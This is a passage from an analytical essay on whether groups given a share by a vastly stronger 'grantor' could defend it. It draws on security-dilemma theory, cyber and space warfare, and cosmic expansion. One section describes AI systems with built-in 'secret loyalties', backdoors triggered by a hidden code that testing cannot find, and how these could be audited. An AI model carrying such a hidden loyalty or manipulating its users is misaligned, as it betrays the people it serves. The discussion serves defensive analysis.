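Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why states that only want to keep what they have still arm against each other. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, which is the *security dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Good intentions don't remove the problem, because governments change their minds and cannot bind their successors.

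How bad the dilemma is depends on whether holding territory is easier than taking it, and on whether other states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Jervis combined these two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive arms look the same** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and whoever strikes first gains | Arming still worries others, but states can be safe with modest forces |
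| **Defensive and offensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression can still succeed | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and aggressors give themselves away |

By 1914, trenches and machine guns had given defenders an overwhelming advantage, but European leaders thought they lived in something close to the most dangerous world. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that attackers win, so they recruited allies early, raced to arm and felt strong pressure to strike first. If both sides had known that defenders had the advantage, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody.

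In his example of the safest world, both nuclear powers rely on missile submarines. Each side's submarines could destroy the other's cities in retaliation but could not find and sink the other's submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

Conditions are *defence-dominant* when holding something takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Jervis expected a large enough defensive advantage to make aggression next to impossible between states of roughly equal size. The hundred groups are equal to each other, but the grantor has 900 times the resources of any one of them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites a military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's force at the point of attack. At that ratio, the grantor could overwhelm a group that put all its resources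 into defence by committing a third of one percent of its own. If the grantor were willing to commit ten percent, the group could hold out only if attack took ninety times the resources of defence.

If attack starts with a very large advantage over defence, modest defences could leave the hundred groups worse off in their dealings with each other by reducing that advantage only to a moderate one. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive forces to deter each other and any war is long and costly. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short. The states do best when defence has a large advantage.

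Purely defensive arms can also help an aggressor. Hitler built forts on Germany's western border, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once they saw that France could not enter Germany. Jervis adds that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield. A group that nobody could invade might feel free to attack its neighbours. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a school of thought called offensive realism, according to which any attempt to show peaceful intentions through the choice of arms will fail, because aggressors have every reason to look peaceful too.

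### When more spending helps the defender

The advantage can also shift between attacker and defender as both spend more. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, but may find a wall along the whole border very hard to get past. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany avoided in 1940 by coming through Belgium. Cost was one reason France had not extended them.

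They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system has N unknown flaws, and that the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that still work. The table shows the result for ten flaws. It adds the case of an attacker with so many resources that it finds all ten.

| Flaws the defender repairs | Left for an attacker who finds as many as the defender | Left for an attacker who finds all ten |
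|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When attacker and defender have equal resources, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. Against a much stronger attacker, every repair helps, but the defender has to make nearly all of them, because a single remaining flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed. Once the defender has repaired all ten flaws, the attacker gains nothing from having 900 times the defender's resources. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is rarely true of software that people keep changing.

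Their model of a ground invasion has a similar feature. Suppose there are ten places to attack, only one unit of force fits at each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through. A defender with half a unit at each place, or five units in all, can then stop an army of any size. But the model covers only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that further rounds would not change the basic pattern, though they did not study this in depth. Still, a grantor with almost unlimited reserves could keep attacking until the defender's ran out.

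Missile defence is less promising. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every missile, four percent of the missiles get through. An attack with 100 missiles then scores four hits. If both sides have ten times as many weapons, it scores forty. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the air to stop every missile, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defensive drones might be able to stop every attacker, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn.

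A weak party therefore has a chance against a strong one if an attacker has a limited number of ways in and the weak party can close them all. AI could help by making it easier to search for flaws or build huge numbers of drones, but a stronger attacker could use AI to do the same.

### What the AI could do for a group

The simplest thing a good AI adviser could do for recipients is read the deal, which would make them harder to trick into signing their share away. It could also watch for breaches. *defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of design sketches, proposes AI tools that find possible deals, monitor them and hold the parties to account.

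Using an AI to monitor the grantor takes little energy or computing power, but it requires evidence unfiltered by the grantor, so the group needs its own sensors or a right to inspect. Even then, the AI can only raise the alarm, and a warning is little use to a group that can't fight back, as in Boix and Svolik's model. Monitoring threatens others less than weapons do, but sensors that detect an attack can also find targets, and tools that help the groups agree on a common defence could also help some of them gang up on the rest.

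A grantor might find it easier to take a share by persuasion than by force. With better AI, it could study a group's members, talk them into selling or turn them against each other. The group's own AI could check claims and warn people when someone was trying to mislead them. It would not need factories to do this, but it would have to understand persuasion nearly as well as the grantor's AI. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to persuade people, so the group's AI probably could not block them all the way it might fix all the flaws in a program. A simple rule, such as a hundred-year wait before any sale takes effect, might protect the group better than clever advice.

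An AI that can recognise manipulation can probably also manipulate the neighbours or its own group. If everything people hear passes through one AI, whoever controls that AI has great power over them. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the strategic effects of AI, suggests in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) that people can compare several systems with different biases instead of having to find a single one they can trust.

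A small group has better prospects in computer security, where the number of flaws is finite and a repair can be copied with almost no effort. But it might first have to survive a dangerous period. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) forecasts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. AI can easily speed up the search for flaws and the writing of attacks, whereas defenders have to check alerts, coordinate people and fix complicated systems that are in constant use. In the longer term, AI could continuously search a defender's systems for flaws and repair them. This might give defenders a lasting advantage, because they can see all of their own systems and attackers cannot. Defenders could also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its designers specified.

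To reach that point, a group would need plenty of computing power and the freedom to rewrite everything it runs, including the AI itself, which is another target for attackers. The AI could also find flaws in a neighbour's software, but this threat shrinks as everyone makes repairs, and a group can share its repairs with the others without losing much. In this respect computer security could come close to Jervis's safest world, though only after the period when attackers have the advantage.

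Secure software does not stop a missile from hitting the building where it runs. Jervis observed that states that could survive a surprise attack had more time to check whether a threat was real, and so less reason to strike first. A group could copy its AI to thousands of distant sites so that no single attack could destroy it. This would threaten nobody, since inactive copies are harmless.

The grantor's 900-fold advantage matters most in physical defence. An AI can design weapons and direct them, but the group needs mines, factories and energy to build them. A thousandth of all reachable resources would eventually supply far more mines, factories and energy than any state has ever had. Until then, the group could plan a defence very well but build little of it, and the grantor could build faster. Unless distance greatly increases the resources needed to attack, as it might between stars,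 a good AI would not make up for the difference in resources.

Physical defences also pose the greatest threat to others. Jervis calls a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's land. Forts, fixed guns and mines qualify because they can't move. He also includes Russia's unusual railway gauge, which hindered foreign trains. Even if a group relied on such weapons, the factories that made them could switch to making missiles, and the AI that directed them could plan an invasion.

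### An AI that the grantor built

A group's AI can do these jobs only if it works for the group. If the grantor supplied it, the group could not easily check whether it does. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse how a small group could use AI to seize a country. One danger they describe is a *secret loyalty*, in which an AI appears to serve its official owner but acts for somebody else when it matters. The head of an AI company, for instance, could have secret loyalties built into systems that the government and the army later adopt. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on.

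Ordinary testing might never reveal this. Suppose an AI behaves perfectly until it receives a code of twenty random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such codes, and a group that tried a billion every second would need more than 600 billion years to try them all. The group would do better to examine the AI's internal workings, but it would need tools that did not come from the grantor.

Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering, and access to powerful AI for several parties instead of one. Drexler thinks people can build confidence in a supply chain even if they start with imperfect tools. For example, if three checkers each miss a hidden loyalty one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if the grantor designed all three, it could make them miss the same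 loyalty. Recipients would therefore be much safer with checkers and computers that they had built themselves or obtained from the grantor's rivals before it became dominant.

A well-meaning grantor might keep a hidden switch for a good reason, such as stopping a reckless group from attacking its neighbours. But the switch would work equally well on harmless groups. Even if the grantor had left it out, the groups might be unable to confirm this, so they would have to plan as if it were there.

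Even an AI with no secret loyalty depends on chips. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes slowing down dangerous AI in an emergency with a "soft pause", which would use controls on industrial hardware to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. A grantor with similar control over a recipient's chips could disable the recipient's aligned AI just before taking the share back.

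Each update the recipient accepts could bring a new secret loyalty into its AI, but if it refuses updates, its AI falls behind. Suppose the two sides' systems start out equal, and the grantor's ability to attack doubles every year while the recipient's ability to defend doubles every two years. After ten years, the grantor is ahead by a factor of 32. The gap would matter less for software that was already free of flaws, or if technology reached a ceiling that the recipient could also reach. A grantor that wanted its recipients to be independent could wait until technology was near that ceiling, but until then they would have to rely on its promise.

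Customers of AI companies already depend on their suppliers in a milder way. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. They could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put its ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend. Restricting access may have been a sensible precaution, but everyone else had to defend themselves without the model.

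Anyone who wants an AI that its supplier can't withdraw can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. As Raschka discusses in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), these models lag behind the best closed ones, by some months at the end of 2026. Users control their own copy, but still have to trust whoever trained the model.

The National Academies doubt that limits on access to powerful AI will last, because models and methods spread around the world in many ways. That is reassuring for today's customers, who can choose between rival developers in several countries, but a dominant actor would have no rivals and might well prefer to keep the best systems for itself. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, including missiles, surveillance and supercomputers.

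### The case for spreading defensive technology

Some writers hope to avoid this dependence by making defence so good that nobody needs a protector. Buterin, who founded the blockchain Ethereum, calls his version *d/acc*, short for decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving power to a central authority, rather than slow down or speed up all technology. The announcement of *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) lists secure cryptography, better public reasoning, defence against disease, decentralised AI and physical resilience.

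One reply to Bostrom's case for central control is that if every group could by itself stop a virus, a computer attack or an invasion, the groups would have less need for an overwhelmingly powerful actor to keep the peace. Being able to defend themselves would also reduce the danger from reckless neighbours, since a group that can protect itself doesn't need to know which of the other ninety-nine is dangerous.

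Drexler's proposal relies more on verification. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he argues that advanced AI could design and build huge numbers of tightly constrained defensive weapons, along with systems that let each side check what the other has built. The inspections would show that a weapon was defensive without revealing other secrets, such as a fortress's weak points. He thinks this could move the world from Jervis's most dangerous category to his safest.

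Drexler illustrates the incentives with invented payoffs for two great powers. If both choose defence, each gets 95. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. On these figures, if a failed bid for domination means being dominated, a state should make one only if it is more than 97.5 percent sure of winning. No state in an AI race could be that sure, so he expects uncertainty to push rivals towards a settlement.

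A dominant actor would be that sure. It would give up 5 out of 100 by leaving others secure, so even mild goodwill might lead it to accept Drexler's settlement. But it would not face the pressure that he expects to make rival powers negotiate, and the recipients could not apply any. The argument is much stronger before one actor has won than afterwards.

Drexler considers the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy weapons on a similar scale. Suppose stopping a missile costs three times as much as building one. Defence still works if the defenders can spend more than three times as much as the attackers, and if inspections stop anyone from secretly building more missiles. This makes sense for a large coalition facing a few cheats. But the recipients' potential attacker is the grantor, which has by far the most resources, so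 it would have to limit its own weapons and let the recipients verify that it had. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler asserts that defence can be stable even when resources are very unequal. Recipients would need this to be true, but he defers the argument for it.

### The trouble with a general-purpose defender

The main objection to both proposals is that a capable AI, unlike an air filter, is not purely defensive. Designing a vaccine requires detailed knowledge of viruses, and commanding a fortress requires an understanding of how to attack one. At disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. AI is even harder to classify, because its owner can switch it from defence to attack by giving it different instructions.

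Jervis quotes a good answer to de Madariaga from Sir John Simon, then the British foreign secretary, who said that some cases are clearly on one side of the line even though nobody can draw it exactly. The groups could limit what each other's AI controls without restricting the AI itself. An AI that controlled a fort and fixed guns but no ships could not invade anybody, however brilliant it was. Inspectors can count ships far more easily than they can judge what an AI might do.

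But Jervis thought such limits gave warning of an attack partly because offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. Drexler expects advanced AI to shorten changes in military forces to years or even months. Rapid production would help a group build its defences before the grantor changed its mind, but it would also help a group switch its factories to building invasion ships between inspections. Inspections would have to be almost continuous, and the inspecting AI would need protection from secret loyalties.

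The grantor could instead supply AI systems that were good only at narrow jobs, such as checking contracts and repairing software. These would alarm the neighbours less, but they might not be able to protect the group against a general-purpose AI that combined a legal trick, a computer attack and a campaign of persuasion. The group would also have to ask the grantor for anything these systems couldn't do.

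Neighbours can also judge a group's intentions by how many weapons it has. In January 1939, when Mussolini said that Hitler was arming only for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack, so it could not need more weapons for that purpose. A recipient could always reply that it did need more, because the grantor had 900 times its resources. It might well be sincere, but that would not reassure its neighbours unless the weapons could not leave its territory.

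## Could recipients hold star systems or galaxies against the grantor?

Distance might do more than any inspector could to stop a group's weapons from threatening its neighbours. A laser can deflect a projectile one light-hour away, but it is almost useless against a moving target in another galaxy. A group could own thousands of such lasers without endangering anyone far enough away who kept moving.

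In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that get them first could hold them indefinitely. Owners might trade stars or give them away, but nobody could seize them. On Earth, defenders' advantages have always been temporary, because attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent once people have discovered almost every possible technology, since no new weapon would then overcome it. The first division of the stars would matter enormously, whether they went to the first to arrive, the highest bidder or groups chosen by a dominant actor.

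A grantor might therefore be able to make its gift permanent just by letting the recipients settle far away. Whether this would work depends on how hard it is to conquer a star system or a galaxy.

### Three ways to attack a galaxy

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge analyses a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light years away. He assumes that each galaxy has a civilisation that can use all of the galaxy's energy and has no technology left to discover, and that nothing travels faster than light. Millidge warns that he is not a physicist, and some of his arithmetic is wrong, but most of it is easy to check.

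#### Lasers

The attacker surrounds its stars with solar collectors, known as *Dyson spheres*, and uses the energy to power lasers. Millidge supposes that the lasers could together focus 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. The defender would get no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the attack.

Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which this beam would deliver in a millisecond. Millidge says ten microseconds, which is a hundred times too short, and Rob Wiblin repeats the mistake in a video version for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The error makes no practical difference, because light takes about 40 milliseconds to cross the planet.

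Millidge's figure for the size of the laser is further off. Light spreads out as it travels, and roughly

width of the spot = wavelength × distance / width of the mirror.

Focusing light with a wavelength of one micron on a 300-kilometre spot in the next galaxy, Andromeda, requires a mirror, or an array of mirrors working as one, about 80 million kilometres wide. This is half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge says thousands of kilometres, but another of his figures implies a width close to 80 million. He estimates that a telescope array 100 times as wide as the distance to the Sun could make out a one-kilometre detail in Andromeda. The same formula applies to aiming light, so a 300-kilometre spot would need an array a third as wide as the distance to the Sun.

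*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of the essay, points out this mistake but overcorrects. The mirrors it calls for, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres wide, would produce a spot less than 300 metres across.

Even with this correction, the beam would kill everyone on a planet. A mirror 5,000 kilometres wide would spread the beam over nearly five million kilometres, about twelve times the distance to the Moon. The Earth would receive only seven millionths of the light, but that would be enough to destroy it in a little over two minutes. A civilisation with Dyson spheres could probably build the larger mirror too, since its area would be less than two percent of that of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance.

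The age of the attacker's information limits lasers. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there, so the information is five million years old by the time the beam arrives. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit. But if a space habitat changes its speed by 100 metres per second, about the speed of a high-speed train, then five million years later it could be anywhere within about 1.7 light years of where the attacker expected it. If the attacker spread the whole beam over that area, the habitat would receive less than a tenth as much light as the Earth gets from the Sun.

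Millidge therefore advises a civilisation that fears attack to leave its planets. It should extract the hydrogen from its stars and share it among billions of habitats, which would burn it in fusion reactors and keep changing their orbits. Attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". He also suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but according to the critique, the black hole's gravity would bend the beam around it and focus the light on the far side.

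#### Projectiles

A projectile can look for its target on the way and steer towards it. At 0.9 times the speed of light (0.9c), each kilogram carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb. But the defender can see it coming, because light from the launch arrives first. The longest possible warning is the difference between the two travel times:

2.5 million/0.9 − 2.5 million ≈ 278,000 years.

Millidge rounds this to 250,000 years. At 0.99c it would be about 25,000. Attackers would keep their projectiles cold and dark, so a defender might not notice them until much later. Millidge expects defenders to win this contest in the end. They could place sensors far outside their galaxy, where a large, fast object would stand out, and scatter dust that would light up anything flying through it.

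The defender only has to push a projectile far enough off course to miss, without destroying it. The critique objects that this is harder than it sounds, but its energy estimate supports Millidge's conclusion. Suppose a billion-kilogram projectile is one light-hour away when the defender opens fire, which leaves 4,000 seconds before impact. To make it miss by 100 kilometres, the defender has to push it sideways at 25 metres per second, which the critique estimates would take 10²⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a millionth of a second, and the attacker needed at least 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much, to launch the projectile.

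The projectile could steer back or break into thousands of pieces, so the defender would also have to blind its sensors or wreck its engines. The outcome depends a lot on how many shots miss.

#### Invasion fleets

To own a galaxy rather than just destroy its industry, an attacker eventually has to land something there, and whatever it lands must first slow down. If a ship's exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, about the best fusion could do, a ship travelling at 0.9c needs a starting mass of roughly 2.5 million tonnes for every tonne it lands, nearly all of it fuel for braking. At 0.5c it needs only about 240 tonnes, but the defender could then have 2.5 million years of warning.

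A ship could also brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic sail through the thin gas between the stars. Millidge points out that either method would glow brightly for thousands of years, so the defenders would see the fleet coming. They would have all their factories close by, while the fleet's supplies would be millions of years away.

He thinks the best plan would combine all three weapons. The attacker would time the lasers and projectiles to hit together, keep up the bombardment for millions of years, and then send small probes that copy themselves using the wreckage. The attacker would not see the results of its first laser strike until five million years after firing.

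Millidge judges that a prepared defender would survive this with a fairly small part of its resources, and that the attacker would use more resources than it gained by conquering the galaxy. Correcting the errors slightly strengthens this conclusion, because it makes long-range lasers harder to build. If the conclusion is right, waiting could not make conquest worthwhile for a grantor, although it could make breaking a promise worthwhile, because a galaxy contains a fixed amount of fuel and seizing it would burn more than that.

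To get this safety, the defender has to give up its most efficient collectors or accept that it may lose them. A civilisation spread over light years would also think more slowly than one packed around a single star, because signals would take longer to pass between its parts.

### A grantor with 900 times as much

Millidge assumes two civilisations of about the same size, both fully developed and expecting trouble. The critique calls this circular, because two equal sides are likely to reach a standoff whatever weapons they have. The grantor in the opening example, by contrast, has 900 times the resources of any one recipient.

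Between distant galaxies, even 900 galaxies might not be able to overpower one. Their combined beam would be 900 times brighter than a single galaxy's and could probably destroy the habitat that had changed its speed by 100 metres per second. But the area the attackers have to cover grows with the square of the change in speed, so a change of three kilometres per second, thirty times as much, would make the habitat as safe as it was against one galaxy. Ordinary rockets can already change speed by that much.

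The grantor could also launch 900 times as many projectiles as the recipient. If deflecting a projectile takes a millionth of the energy needed to launch it, the recipient would still have far more energy than it needed to deflect them all. If only one in a thousand of its attempts worked, it would have roughly enough. A recipient with good sensors therefore has a chance against the grantor, although it may have none if the first strike destroys those sensors.

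All these advantages are smaller over shorter distances. Millidge says that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy, though he still gives defence a small advantage. The table applies the same formulas to three distances.

| | Nearest star (4.25 light years) | A star 1,000 light years away | Andromeda (2.5 million light years) |
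|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when its laser hits | 8.5 years | 2,000 years | 5 million years |
| How far a habitat can stray in that time by changing its speed by 100 metres per second | 27 million km | 6 billion km | 1.7 light years |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9c | 6 months | 111 years | 278,000 years |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 0.99c | 16 days | 10 years | 25,000 years |
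| Mirror needed for a 300 km laser spot | 130 km | 32,000 km | 79 million km |

A habitat near the closest star could not hide in the same way. An attacker with the energy of a single star could light every place the habitat might be more than a hundred times as brightly as the Sun lights the Earth. That would probably ruin anything built for ordinary sunlight.

Inside one solar system, the attacker's information is only minutes or hours old. Whoever builds solar collectors closest to the Sun can also shade everyone else's without firing at anyone.

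Fear of other powers might restrain an attacker. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* reports an argument by Janne Korhonen, one of the few people to have studied interstellar war, that even vastly more advanced aliens would be very unlikely to attack. The article adds that neighbouring civilisations might see the aggression and join the battle. If one actor were dominant, the only neighbours would be the other ninety-nine groups, which together have a ninth of the grantor's resources and might not learn of the attack until millions of years later.

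### Why attackers do well in Earth orbit

People who study real weapons in space are often much less optimistic about defence. In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, argues that attackers already have an advantage in Earth orbit and that it is growing. Goodman compares what each side has to spend. The 24 satellites needed for GPS would cost about $11.9 billion at the price of the newest model. In one experiment, a $420 radio jammed a drone's GPS signal at close range, and a jammer that worked over militarily useful distances would typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million shooting down a satellite worth hundreds of millions.

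The cost of launching a kilogram into orbit fell from $11,600 in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018, which makes it cheaper to replace lost satellites but also to put weapons in orbit. Better tracking leaves fewer places to hide. But Goodman uses "offense dominant" loosely, to mean that attack is easier than usual, not necessarily easier than defence.

Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (2025) also argues that attackers have the advantage in space. Defenders on land can hide, dig in and draw on nearby supplies, but in space they are easy to see and far from any base. Kleitz concludes that the best defence there is an immediate counterattack. This would be a problem for recipients, because weapons that could strike back at the grantor are the kind most likely to alarm it.

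Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* takes the opposite view, that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to defenders. An attacker has to shoot down many cheap satellites to do much damage.

These writers disagree with Millidge less than they seem to. He expects attackers to win under the conditions a traditional satellite faces: it is expensive, follows a predictable path and passes within a few hundred or a few thousand kilometres of enemy missiles. A network of thousands of satellites is a small version of his fog. Goodman also accepts that greater distances generally favour the defender.

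Kleitz's point about supplies applies in reverse to a fully settled galaxy. A satellite is far from the factories that built it, but the people of a settled galaxy have their factories with them, and the invader is far from its own. A new colony is more like the satellite, because it has only a few installations, all easy to find, and everything it owns came from somewhere else.

### While the colony is young

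Every recipient would start out in this position. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft would carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industry from local materials, along with a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

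A dominant actor would probably control the Sun's energy, so recipients might have to ask it for their spacecraft. Everything in the new galaxy would then descend from one small machine made by the grantor. If the AI on board were secretly loyal to the grantor, or if the grantor could send it instructions, the grantor could take the galaxy back without sending a force to fight for it, so distance would not protect the recipients.

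Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests openly putting the grantor's power on board. Every probe would carry an AI that enforces a few universal rules, including respect for property. The AI would keep a decisive military advantage inside each colony and might monitor the colony's industry to preserve it. If it worked as intended, it could protect recipients from one another and from the grantor. But if the grantor could change the AI's rules, every colony would contain, from the first day, a force that the grantor could use against it. The proposal suggests that these AIs might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted permanently out of contact.

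Suppose instead that a group has a probe it can trust and sends it to Andromeda at 0.9c. The trip takes 2.78 million years. If the grantor changes its mind and sends its own probe at 0.99c, that trip takes only 2.53 million years, so the grantor could launch 250,000 years after the group and still arrive first. If the group's probe flew at 0.99c and the grantor's at 0.999c, the grantor would have only about 23,000 years to change its mind. A faster probe can therefore make a recipient more secure than many weapons would.

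Once the group has landed, it still needs time to spread out. Gwern's *Colder War* lists four features of the early Cold War that made a first strike tempting. Attacks could come from many places at once, each would be devastating, and nobody could guard against them or see them coming early enough to respond. All four could apply to a colony with a handful of factories around one star if the grantor had a base nearby. Millidge also treats young civilisations as an exception to his argument, because an attacker could wipe one out with far fewer resources than a mature one would require.

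The grantor would also know that the colony was about to become much harder to take. As in the models of shifting power, a grantor with any doubts about its gift would then have a reason to act early. A grantor without holdings nearby could not act in time, because light from the landing in Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to reach it.

Wiblin expects groups to claim most galaxies during a land grab lasting a few million years, after which owners would be very hard to dislodge. The land grab would be short compared with the billions of years a share might last, but thousands of times longer than any autonomy deal that governments have kept.

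### Galaxies that drift out of reach

A recipient that survives long enough may end up beyond the reach of any weapon. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light leaving one group would then never reach the next, so no weapon or fleet could either. Ord calculates that even neighbouring groups will be cut off from each other in about 150 billion years, roughly eleven times the present age of the universe. He also cites estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion years.

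More distant galaxies become safe from the Earth sooner. Anything leaving the Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, and about three galaxies pass beyond this limit every year. A galaxy now 16 billion light years away will be out of reach in about half a billion years, and one now a billion light years away will be out of reach in roughly 50 billion years.

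Cosmic expansion also weakens attacks by slowing projectiles in transit. A projectile launched at 0.9c moves at about 0.72c relative to the galaxies around it by the time distances have doubled.

But the hundred groups have to worry about everything the grantor owns, not only its weapons on Earth. Ord's figures imply that about 16 billion galaxies are still within reach. Each group would get about 16 million of them, and the grantor would keep nearly 15 billion. If the grantor scattered the groups' galaxies among its own, almost every one would be next to a galaxy held by a potential attacker. If each group's galaxies formed one compact block, only about one in forty would lie on the block's edge.

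The expansion of the universe never separates galaxies that gravity holds together. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group with 54 others, including Andromeda, and these will stay within reach of each other indefinitely. If a recipient took Andromeda and the grantor kept the Milky Way, the recipient would always need defences. A recipient with a whole group of galaxies to itself would need them only until expansion had cut it off from the grantor.

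All of this depends on the standard cosmological model. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that these limits may not hold if the expansion of the universe does not keep accelerating. A recipient would therefore be unwise to rely on them instead of maintaining its defences over the next hundred billion years.

### What a grantor would have to do, and in what order

A grantor that wanted its recipients to be able to hold their shares would have to act before anything left the solar system. The recipients would need to build their own probes or thoroughly check the ones they were given, since nobody can inspect a probe in flight. They would also need to decide for themselves whose instructions the probes would accept. A mistake at this stage could undo everything that followed, because distance would not protect a colony that had the grantor's AI inside it.

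The grantor would then have to draw boundaries between gravitationally bound groups of galaxies. Each recipient would get whole groups, in as compact a block as possible, with no outposts of the grantor inside. Giving recipients a fair share of the stars in every galaxy instead would leave them permanently within range of everyone else.

After that, the recipients' probes would have to leave first and travel at the highest speed anyone could reach. Giving recipients their own launchers would be risky, because a machine that can send a probe to Andromeda at 0.99c can also fire a projectile at Earth. But the grantor could keep the launcher and use it to send probes that the recipients had checked. The recipients would then acquire the means to defend themselves only once they were millions of light years away, where they would find it hard to attack the grantor. This would greatly reduce the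 threat that makes rulers on Earth reluctant to share power.

A newly arrived group would be safer if it first built sensors, hidden spare factories and scattered copies of the colony's AI, and then lasers and moving habitats. Building Dyson spheres straight away would be tempting because they are the quickest route to enormous amounts of energy, but they are also the easiest targets. The group would still need some energy collectors to power everything else, and it should treat them as expendable.

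Meanwhile the grantor would have to stay out of the surrounding galaxies. If it did, and gave recipients probes almost as fast as its own, it might need to keep its word for only a few tens of thousands of years. If it settled those galaxies at the same time, it might have to do so for millions of years, until the recipients' defences were ready. Even the shorter period is much longer than recorded history, so these steps reduce the recipients' dependence on the grantor's goodwill without removing it.

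No order of steps would do the same for people who want to stay on Earth or near the Sun, because their share would always be within easy range of the grantor, however long they had to prepare. Most people alive today would probably care more about that share than about 16 million galaxies they would never see.

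## Could recipients who are safe from conquest still do each other grave harm?

A recipient that nobody can conquer may still be dangerous. Lasers and moving habitats can keep invaders out of a galaxy, but they don't limit what its owner does inside. The owner might create great suffering there, for its own reasons or to extort something from people who care. It might also set off a disaster that spreads from galaxy to galaxy without an army.

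### Threats that need no army

Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Forethought uses this example in *Convergence and Compromise* to show how a value-destroying threat differs from moral trade. Both sides of a trade think it has improved the world, but after a threat Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

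Carrying out a few threats could do damage out of all proportion to the resources used. Suppose people spend a fraction x of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things, and that the bad produced by a unit of resources weighs w times as much as the good. Compared with a future in which everything goes to good things, the value is

(1 − x) − w·x.

Forethought considers the case where x is 1 percent. If w is 1, as it might be for a classical utilitarian, the future keeps 98 percent of its value. If w is 100, the figure is −1 percent, which is worse than no future at all.

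Each of the hundred groups holds 0.1 percent of all resources. With w at 100, one group that spent its whole share on carrying out a threat would destroy about a tenth of the future's value, and ten such groups would destroy all of it. People might put w that high because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. It could also be that high if the worst experiences take far fewer resources to produce than any happiness that could make up for them.

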